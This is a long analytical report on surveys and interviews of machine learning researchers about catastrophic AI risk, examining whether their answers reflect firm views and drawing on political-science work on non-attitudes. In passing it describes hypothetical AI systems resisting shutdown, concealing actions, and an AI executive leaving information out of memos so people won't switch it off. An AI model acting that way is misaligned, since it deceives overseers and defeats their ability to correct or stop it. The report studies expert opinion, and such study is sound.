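# Why most machine learning researchers hold no firm view on catastrophic AI risk

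## What would count as having a firm view on catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes death or a loss of human control on a very large scale, through misuse, accident, or systems acting against human intent. Machine learning researchers design, train and study these systems, so they seem well placed to judge the risk. Yet in surveys few of them dismiss it outright, few rank it as their top worry, and many give answers that change with the wording of the question. This may mean that most researchers hold no firm view. Whether this is right depends on what a firm view is, and on what people without one are doing when they answer a survey. Political scientists have argued about the same problem with voters since the 1960s.

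### What the risk covers

An example of misuse is a person with little training who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An accident needs no bad intent. For example, an AI system that runs part of a power grid could make an error, and the failure could spread before anyone understands it. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and getting control back is extremely costly or impossible. One example would be a system that conceals its actions and resists attempts to shut it down. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a 2026 paper on what control means, argues that enough disruption by AI could leave humans without control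 even if nothing else gained it.

A California law of September 2025 sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently disempower it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also counts a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from as existential.

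Whether a researcher has a firm view can depend on how severe a catastrophe is meant. A person could be quite sure that an AI system will one day contribute to 50 deaths and have no opinion about extinction. It can also depend on the cause. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) distinguishes loss of control, competitive pressure, organisational failure and malicious use, and a researcher may have thought hard about malicious use without considering the other three.

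### Who the researchers are

The field consists of graduate students, university academics, scientists and engineers at companies, and a small minority who work on safety. Surveys mostly find researchers through their publications. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey to date, contacted people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 of them answered. This method misses company engineers who do not publish, and it counts a student with one paper the same as a professor with two hundred.

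In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a much smaller sample of 111 people and used a looser rule for inclusion. Participants needed either a year's experience in a machine learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on safety. The 9% figure does not indicate what share of the field works on safety, because most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that hosted the survey.

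### Two ideas behind the survey questions

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. This is difficult because developers cannot install a goal directly. They reward behaviour during training, and more than one goal may fit the behaviour they reward. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Grace and colleagues gave their respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the worry, that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and then asked how important and how hard the problem was, and how valuable it was to work on it now.

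Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. For example, a system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess could not succeed once switched off, and both would do better with more computing power. According to this argument, such systems would try to stay on even if nobody programmed them to. Whether real systems will behave this way is in dispute.

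Field asked respondents whether they agreed with two statements related to instrumental convergence, "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Someone who accepts instrumental convergence has a reason to doubt the second statement, because a capable system would have a reason to stop people from turning it off. Someone who has never encountered the idea may agree with the second statement without knowing there is an argument against it. Familiarity with the term is a poor guide to who has the idea, though, because more of Field's respondents agreed with the statement about self-preservation than knew the term "instrumental convergence" well.

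### Five researchers who all answer 5%

In this report, a firm view is an opinion that a person has thought about, can give reasons for, and repeats when asked at another time or in different words. It need not be confident or extreme. For example, a researcher has a firm view if they have put the risk at 10% for years and can explain why they don't put it at 1% or 50%.

Suppose five researchers get a questionnaire asking for the probability that AI causes human extinction, and each types 5%, the median answer Grace and colleagues got to one such question.

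A researcher who had never considered catastrophic AI risk before opening a questionnaire might answer 5% because it looked like a sensible small number. This is a non-attitude, an answer made up on the spot by someone who had no opinion.

The second researcher has read the arguments and suspended judgement on the size of the risk. She thinks nobody can estimate it, and may be very sure of that, but she entered a figure because the form required one.

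The third is ambivalent. He sees both high risks and high benefits, so his answers vary. He is closer to having two opinions than to having none, though the two cases are easy to confuse.

The fourth is indifferent. She knows the subject exists and could learn the main arguments in an afternoon, but she does not see why she should. Although she is aware of the risk, she does not consider it in her own work, discuss it with colleagues or act on it, and this lack of engagement shows her indifference more than her answer does.

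The fifth researcher has a firm view. He puts the risk at 30% but prefers not to say so, perhaps because he expects his colleagues to find it odd.

Someone who puts the risk near zero and can explain why has a firm view, as much as any campaigner does. Bengio and colleagues record that some experts think AI systems will never develop the abilities that a loss of control would require, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first. Two prominent researchers cited by Field hold firm views at opposite ends. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

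### Vague minds, vague questions or mixed feelings

The idea that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

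The third interview gave stronger evidence, because Converse could predict people's answers in it as well from the first interview as from the second. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have been the better guide. He concluded that only one plausible model fitted the data, in which some people had perfectly stable opinions and everybody else answered at random. For example, if six of twenty people have real opinions and repeat them, and the other fourteen flip coins, on average seven of the fourteen will give the same answer twice by luck, so thirteen of the twenty will look consistent.

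Converse tested the model on his most abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power, and it fitted the answers almost perfectly. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

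Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that people's attitudes are stable and that the problem is the questions, whose wording respondents struggle to interpret. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, summarized the dispute as "vague minds" against "vague questions". Converse's original paper already contained a reply. People who brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews gave far more stable answers to the standard questions on it, so the same wording worked well enough for people who cared. This reply is good but incomplete, because people who care about a subject are probably also better at interpreting a vague question about it.

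*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) explains survey answers in terms of "considerations", which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. Zaller and Feldman assume that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, and that they answer a question by averaging over the considerations that come to mind at that moment. They also assume that what comes to mind is partly chance, but is more likely to be something the person has thought about recently, including the previous question on the form.

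A hypothetical case shows how this produces unstable answers. Suppose seven in ten of the considerations a researcher knows favour worry about AI. If she answers from the first one that occurs to her, she will give the same answer on two occasions only 58% of the time, compared with 50% if she flipped a coin. If she thinks longer, drawing five considerations from the same set and going with the majority, the figure rises to about 73%.

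In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, but the figure was 73% among those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia. In Zaller and Feldman's own interviews, a teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. When interviewers had people stop and think before answering, roughly three-quarters showed some sign of conflict over the issue. Zaller and Feldman found in the earlier paper that even the least informed people usually had one or two relevant things to say, which makes it unlikely that the public answers at random.

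It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI researchers, because the people studied were ordinary adults and the interviews about considerations covered familiar matters such as jobs and public services. AI-caused extinction is more remote, closer to the abstract question on which Converse's model did best. Converse's account would probably fit people who have never encountered the subject, and Zaller and Feldman's would probably fit people who have encountered it a little. Technical training may not protect researchers from these effects, since Zaller and Feldman cite research in which wording and question order swayed all types of respondents. Wording does not always matter, however. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) found that changing how a question framed an issue moved answers in two of the four areas tested. Some attitudes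 also resist these effects, and *Belief systems today* (Kinder, 2006) argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much study as non-attitudes.

### Three tests of firmness

The first test is stability over time. Zaller and Feldman note that two interviews cannot separate a real change of mind from random movement, so the test requires more than two. This matters for AI, where a researcher may have had good reasons to change an opinion between 2022 and 2026. If the change lasts and the researcher can explain it, they may have held a firm view at both dates.

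Second, a firm view stays stable when the question is reworded. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its substance, but it can be hard to change the wording without changing the substance. Grace and colleagues asked one group about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment, another about this happening through human inability to control AI, and another about it happening within 100 years. The last two events are narrower than the first, so a consistent person could give them lower probabilities but never higher ones. Each respondent saw only one version, so a gap between the groups can show that wording matters on average, but not which individuals it sways.

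The third is whether the person can give reasons. It is the only one of the three that tells Converse's coin-flipper from the vacillating teacher, whose answers are equally unstable. On its own it is weak, since articulate people can invent reasons on the spot, so the reasons should also recur. If the two accounts are roughly right, the states described above should look something like this:

| State | Asked again, or in other words | Asked for reasons |
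|---|---|---|
| Never considered | Answer moves at random or follows the wording | Few, or taken from the question itself |
| Suspended judgement | Figure may move; "nobody can know" comes back | Reasons why an estimate is impossible |
| Ambivalence | Answer swings with whatever is on the person's mind | Reasons on both sides |
| Indifference | Answer moves easily | Perhaps some, with little interest in weighing them |
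| Unspoken private view | Stable in confidence, vague or absent in public | Full in confidence, thin in public |
| Denial | Stable and close to zero | Reasons why the risk is negligible |

### Candidate explanations

If many researchers do lack a firm view, they may have had little contact with the arguments, much as a biologist may never have thought of her work as dual-use research, meaning well-intended research whose results could also cause serious harm. They may know the arguments and reasonably withhold judgement. They may think the question falls outside their job because of their professional identity, which is their sense of what someone in their occupation does, knows and is responsible for. Silence among colleagues may have produced pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks the others do not. Or they may be engaged in motivated reasoning,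 letting the conclusion they want to reach shape how they judge the evidence.

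## What do researchers say when asked, and how firm are their answers?

Most of the evidence on how machine learning researchers see catastrophic AI risk comes from three large surveys. In the best-known survey, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the largest, about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. These results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. It is much less clear how many respondents had a view before they took the survey.

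### The 5% figure

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues sent the survey to 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The team offered $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people already worried about AI would have no special reason to take part.

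Nearly all of them answered a question about the long run. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median for extremely bad was 5% and the mean 9%. About 38% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

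About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good future at least a 5% chance. In all, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

Most respondents, then, did not dismiss catastrophe outright. The other 36% gave zero probability to the best outcome, the worst outcome or both, and some of them must have ruled out only the best. The share who dismissed catastrophe could therefore be small or as high as a third, which is more than "few".

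### What worries researchers most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online preprint archive between 2020 and early 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. It reached a broader group than AI Impacts did, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of those who answered worked in universities or research organisations.

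The paper's 7.6% response rate counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 of those responses, or 4.3%. AI Impacts' 15% also counts everyone who entered any answer, but 14% of the people it invited reached the end, compared with 5.3% here.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people surveyed, 3,718 answered, and the team sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control got 4.0%. Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, well behind hype.

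However, researchers' top worries don't measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and be nearly certain that fake videos are already swaying elections. If she can name only one worry, she may well pick the videos because they are happening now, because she could do something about them, or because she read about them that morning.

AI Impacts' own data have the same pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. 54% called the problem in Russell's argument very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than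 other problems in AI.

The 3.4% also understates worry about catastrophic risk in the sense used here, because related answers were split across categories. Besides existential risk and alignment, there were categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these categories would total 12% if no answers overlapped, but one answer could fall into as many as three. Some answers about malicious use may also have referred to mass-casualty weapons. The true figure is probably between 4% and 12%, plus an unknown share of the malicious-use answers. That is still a small minority, though no single topic had a much larger share.

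### High risks and high benefits

The most direct attempt to separate mixed feelings from a lack of feeling is a 2025 article by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, based on 2,352 AI scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues report that it found 40.9% of the scientists ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, 28.8% "ambiguous", 20.6% positive, 9.5% sceptical and only 0.2% indifferent. At first glance, the tiny share who were indifferent counts against the idea that researchers have no view.

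The survey that sorted scientists by their ambivalence about AI is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than it looks. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation (Bao, 2022), evidently describes the same survey, with the same number of respondents and the same 8% response rate. Bao emailed authors at American institutions in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and respondents rated how likely AI was to have various effects on a seven-point scale. The risks used to sort them were greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, and workers losing their jobs to automation. None of these is extinction or loss of control, so a scientist could be classed as thoroughly ambivalent without ever having considered catastrophic AI risk.

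"Ambiguous" respondents gave medium ratings for both risks and benefits. They tended to tick "somewhat likely", the middle of the scale, which someone with no opinion might also choose. So the 28.8% may include many people with no opinion. "Indifferent" respondents gave low ratings for both. Someone who has thought hard about AI and expects it to change very little would count as indifferent.

The size of each group also depends on the method. A statistical procedure finds clusters of people with similar answers, and the analyst decides how many clusters to keep and what to call them. In the dissertation, Bao found 41% ambivalent, 23% supportive, 21% sceptical, 9% ambiguous and 6% indifferent. The ambivalent share is almost identical to the one in the 2025 article and the supportive share is close, but the other shares differ. The indifferent share is thirty times the article's 0.2%, so that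 figure looks unreliable. The finding that about four in ten AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits looks solid.

### Newer evidence

All of this evidence is at least two years old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but doesn't seem to have published the results. In October 2025, Grace still described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a post defending the survey's methods.

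*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the newest risk forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected from a standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the risk at 2% if AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

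The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much milder event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 35% among the general public.

The panel's medians pool answers from several professions, so they are limited evidence of what machine learning researchers think. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the panel's description of its experts as "leading computer scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers, and economists". The institute does not explain in its account of the results how it chose the individual experts.

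The two scenarios separate a researcher's view of the danger from her forecast of how fast AI will progress, while a single probability combines them. She might be settled on 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If a question left the speed open, she could still answer 3% one month and 8% the next, which would look unstable even though the news had changed her mind only about the speed.

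Some evidence suggests that opinion has shifted. In a November news article, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because frontier development is narrower than AI progress as a whole, and researchers can favour a slowdown without feeling hopeful about one.

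### Does changing the question change the answer?

Experiments that vary a question's wording are a better guide to how firm researchers' answers are than any single figure. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked three versions of their extinction question, each to a random group, and got these answers.

| What causes it | People | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
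| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The control version covers only part of what the first version covers, yet its median was twice as high. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than the general category that contains it. Zaller and Feldman's theory would explain it well, because the phrase "inability to control" suggests a reason to worry, while respondents who read "AI advances" have to think of one themselves.

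The doubling is mostly an effect of round numbers, though. People tend to answer 5% or 10% and rarely 7%, so the median would jump from 5% to 10% if the share answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, are a better guide. A gap this size would rarely arise by chance in groups this large, and the medians were also 5% and 10% in the much smaller 2022 survey, so the effect is probably real but modest.

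The gap is larger when compared with what a consistent group would have said. If respondents thought loss of control made up half of the danger, their answers to the question about loss of control should have averaged about 8%.

In the same survey, respondents gave "extremely bad" long-run outcomes a mean probability of 9%, against about 17% across the three extinction questions, though AI Impacts describes the answers to all these questions as similar. The "extremely bad" category includes extinction, and respondents had to assume that very capable machines will exist, which should if anything raise the number. Nearly everyone who answered an extinction question had also answered the one about long-run outcomes, so some of them must have given extinction a higher probability than they had given all extremely bad outcomes together. A few may have had a good reason, such as expecting a less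 capable AI to cause the disaster. For the rest, the most likely explanation is that the long-run question had them divide 100% among five outcomes, which leaves less for each than a question about one event does.

Answers to the two kinds of question also changed differently over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The means for the extinction questions hardly changed. If researchers had become less worried, the means for both kinds of question should have fallen.

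Questions about timing produced much larger effects. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities, such as a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probability by each one. Someone with a definite forecast should give consistent answers either way. The 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities.

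Forecasts for tasks and occupations differ even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, and the same chance that they could do all occupations by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the dates should be close together. They were also more than sixty years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They point out that only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about a job that is hard to automate may well choose a later date, which would be another example of the mechanism Zaller and Feldman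 describe.

These effects concern estimates of when very capable machines will arrive, and a researcher could have a firm view of the risk without having one of the date. Still, much of the case for worry depends on how soon those machines arrive, and an opinion based on a date that can move by seventy years has little support.

Researchers may also express more concern when they have to give a probability than when they have to agree or disagree with a statement. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues of researchers who publish on computational linguistics, which 327 people answered out of a target group of 6,323. Only 36% agreed that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In the same year, 48% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad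 outcome, and most people would call a one-in-ten chance plausible. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups and time limits were different.

### Is it reasonable to ask for a probability?

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts undermines the value of its findings by treating researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and having them forecast it. They argue that this approach reveals little about how uncertain or divided researchers are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation running the survey focuses on existential risk.

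Grace replies in the *FAQ* that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. If that assumption were true, she argues, it would be a good reason for the public to relax. She does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, but she says there is no alternative to guessing, because a government that decides whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about its effects.

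She also criticises the London survey because it had a lower response rate and because the team reported no effort to reduce or measure the bias from people who did not reply, and excluded about 20% of the completed surveys.

Both sides have a point, and they are partly arguing about different things. Grace is right that a median of 5% refutes the claim that no researchers are concerned, and it would do so even if none of the respondents held their answers firmly. It is also hard to argue that her survey conceals disagreement, because she and her colleagues published the individual answers of 800 respondents, which range from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism.

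However, these answers are weak evidence that researchers hold firm views, because almost everybody who is asked for a number gives one. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question in AI Impacts' survey answered it. In the London survey, 542 of the 4,260 people, or 13%, left the question about their greatest worry blank, and a few others wrote that nothing worried them. Some of the blanks will have come from people who disliked typing. But people without an opinion can show that more easily in a text box than when they are asked for a probability, which encourages them to make up a number.

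It is also unclear whether respondents who answer 5% believe the risk is 5%. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts replies that this is a single surprising result, and that someone who really believed in a minuscule risk would type 0% or 1%. That seems right but incomplete, and AI researchers are also more used to numbers than the average graduate. Nobody appears to have run the experiment on them, though it would be cheap.

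Some respondents had trouble with probabilities of any kind. In the 2023 survey, 196 people, about 7%, said an event was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed these answers as errors.

### How many researchers have a view of their own?

The steadiest result in these surveys is the median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, which was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This stability does not establish that researchers hold a settled opinion, because random answers average out, and Converse's coin-flippers would also produce the same totals year after year. AI Impacts drew a new sample each time, so its results cannot show whether any individual would repeat an answer. The median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject, and it did not move even when the expected date for machines that can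 do every task came forward by thirteen years in a single year. Respondents may simply choose 5% when a risk sounds serious and unlikely.

In a 2023 survey, 55% of researchers asked about people's concerns over future risks from AI said they were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. A majority of the same sample gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Both views can be right if the public is worried about the wrong things, but it seems more likely that respondents had not considered the two together.

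The most direct evidence comes from AI Impacts, which asked researchers how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. One option, "a lot", was explained as "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". By the preprint's count, 1,113 people chose that option or the one above it, about 40% of the sample. The other 60% or so did not claim to have their own views. The share with a considered view of catastrophe was probably smaller than 40%, because the question covered social impacts in general and people tend to overstate how much they have thought about things that sound important.

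Most machine learning researchers in 2023 probably held no firm view on catastrophic AI risk, in the sense that they had not thought it through. But their answers were not pure noise, since rewording the extinction question shifted the average by only a few points. Nor were they unconcerned, since 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. Researchers seem to lean towards taking the risk seriously without having worked out how large it is. A sizeable minority does have a considered view, in some cases that the risk is negligible.

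It is hard to say whether this is still true at the end of 2026. The November survey suggests that more researchers now want a slowdown, but a person can want one because of a vague feeling. A proper test would be to ask the same researchers the same questions several times, and to ask for their reasons. The forecasting panel comes closest to this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding report, describes monthly surveys, and panel members explain their forecasts in writing. But people who have to defend a forecast every month will soon form a firm view, even if they started without one.

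## Have researchers met the arguments, and do the arguments change minds?

The simplest explanation for why many researchers have no view of their own is that they have never met the arguments. If so, many of them should be unfamiliar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, and hearing the arguments should change what they think. There is good evidence that many were unfamiliar with these ideas until quite recently, but much weaker evidence that the arguments change minds.

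### Ninety-seven conversations in early 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers by video in February and early March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences in 2021, and the other five were recommended. Most were men working in the United States, the average age was 31, and the largest group was PhD students. In *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, a talk on the early results, Gates (2022) said the invitations did not mention the risks of advanced AI, to avoid biasing the sample.

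The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were more like friendly arguments than questionnaires. To introduce alignment, the interviewer described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and pointed out how hard it is to express such goals mathematically. To introduce instrumental convergence, the interviewer described the same AI noticing that its plans were failing because people kept shutting it down. If people had to approve a one-page memo from the AI, it could leave out whatever might make them refuse. The researchers then said whether they found each argument valid, and the interviewer often replied to their objections.

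About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment, though Gates noted that those who had heard of alignment could not necessarily define it. Most of the researchers had not thought about what the world might look like in fifty years.

The interviewees still had many objections. Many expected that developers would solve alignment in the ordinary course of building AI, or that testing would catch any faults before release. Others replied that humans are not perfectly aligned with each other either, or that alignment need not be perfect. The most common replies to the argument about shutdown were that nobody would design a system's goals that way and that people, or other AIs, would monitor it. Seventeen people thought misuse was the bigger problem. Eleven thought other large-scale risks were worse, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the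 interviews, may have influenced them.

Some of these objections are serious, and specialists still disagree about how much testing can catch. But people didn't stick to their objections for the rest of the hour, which makes the objections weaker evidence of firm views.

### Valid and invalid in the same hour

Many people called the same argument valid at one point and invalid at another. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid. Those figures add up to 113, so at least 18 people, nearly one in five, did both. Of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument, 55 called it valid and 51 called it invalid, so at least 15 did both.

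Something similar happened with forecasts. Thirty people said at some point that AI able to do any human job would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it would. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a later analysis by the interviewer, looked at four of these nine cases, and in all four the person had said "never" first.

A researcher could reasonably say both "valid" and "invalid" during the call. She might accept the alignment argument for today's systems and reject it for future ones, or she might hear a good reply and change her mind. Others may have been agreeing with whatever they had heard last. Of these three, only the first would have needed a settled view before the call.

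The counts are also rough. They come from transcript passages labelled by one person, who had not done the interviews. The interviewer occasionally corrected the labels but did not check them all, and neither person worked blind. The team called the labelling "somewhat haphazard". A few mistakes would change the figure of 18, but it would take many to reduce it to zero.

### What was left five months later

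In late July 2022, the interviewer emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work.

Of the researchers who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. A lasting effect does not necessarily mean persuasion, since some sceptics may have come away with better reasons for their scepticism. That would make their views firmer without making them more worried.

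It is also hard to know how much of the effect the interviews caused, because there was no comparison group. Gates described a series of striking new AI systems released in April and May 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up, and forecasters on one prediction site moved their predicted dates much earlier at the time. Some researchers would presumably have changed their beliefs that summer without being interviewed.

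The 15% is the better guide to engagement. Strangely, none of the researchers who had expressed interest in working on alignment were among the 12 who reported a new action. Those 12 had either said no to such work or given no answer. The numbers are too small to support a theory, but they are a reason not to assume that expressed interest will lead to action.

Of the 97 people interviewed, 58 also said whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 of those (41%) said yes. That share is too high as an estimate for the whole group, because the interviewer tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If nobody else had, the share would be 25% of all 97. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match). Age,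 field and sympathy for the arguments were little or no help in predicting who would be affected.

### Who knows the terms?

Field asked 111 respondents, about 10% of the people invited, to rate how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, not just whether they had heard of them. Two of the ideas were scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

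| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

In Field's survey, 21% of experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence fairly well or well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. At least 37% had heard of it, counting those who knew a little, and the true share must be higher, because the remaining 63% combines people who had never heard of it with people who knew only the name.

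Researchers also don't know some of the terms in their own field. Of the same respondents, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Plenty of people apply it without knowing its name, and the same is probably true of some safety ideas. But the alignment problem is the name of the whole subject, and a third of respondents had at most heard of it.

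### Does unfamiliarity explain a lack of concern?

Field found that respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. This is some evidence that researchers don't answer at random, because random answers to one question would not predict answers to the next. However, people who generally like or distrust AI could give answers that form the same clusters without thinking much about the questions.

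Those in the "tool" cluster were less familiar with safety ideas, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the link is weak, because the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others, but that 15% is just three or four respondents because so few knew the idea.

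Safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation. They of course knew the terms, and on average they strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, while academics and engineers leaned slightly towards it. Every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so only seven of them seem to have answered this part of the survey. Seven people at the far end of both scales could still produce a good part of a correlation as small as −0.23. The correlation would be more informative without them.

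The preprint of AI Impacts' 2023 survey includes a figure that suggests a far stronger link but is almost certainly a misprint. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them only a little. But elsewhere in the preprint, the median for people who had thought more is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The 71% also doesn't fit the result for the whole sample, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance. If it were right, only about 3% of the people in neither group could have done so.

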